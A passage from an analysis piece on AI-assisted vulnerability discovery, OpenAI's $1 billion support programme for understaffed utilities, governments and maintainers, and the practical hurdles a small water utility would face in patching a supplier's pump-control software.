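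More cases like this are likely. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026), a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, expects AI-assisted researchers to keep finding flaws in the same basic software, so more companies will have to coordinate each release. Each additional finder or distributor could reveal the secret, by accident or on purpose.

### A billion dollars for organisations with few staff

Many of the organisations that most need to install such fixes have few people to do it. On 3 September, OpenAI offered $1 billion in support to water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, smaller banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) acknowledges that many of them have limited staff and budgets and depend on old, complicated systems. The programme starts in the United States, and OpenAI aims for recipients to use the money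 within six months.

OpenAI had already offered states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits and help after attacks on American water systems. OpenAI says teams used the support to review code and settings, develop patches and confirm fixes without interrupting water service. It also announced a training pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a group that helps thousands of public bodies defend their networks.

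The announcement doesn't make clear how much of the $1 billion will pay for people. In one place it says the sum covers training, technical support and partnerships as well as access to the models, but in another it describes the whole sum as subsidised access. OpenAI sets the price of that access, so the offer may cost the company much less than $1 billion.

Suppose one person runs the computers at a small town's water utility. An agent finds that anyone who knows a certain address can open the page that controls the pumps. The program belongs to a supplier, so the utility can't repair it. That person has to persuade the supplier to fix it, test the new version on a spare controller, and install it on a night when the town can manage without the pumps for an hour. Until then, they can block outside access to the page, if they know how to do that without locking out the engineer who checks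 the pumps from home.

Credits pay for the search and perhaps for drafting the letter to the supplier. The pilot's hands-on help would be more useful to this utility, but OpenAI has promised it only to an initial group. The six months end in early March 2027, and a supplier that updates its controllers once a year may not have a fix ready by then.
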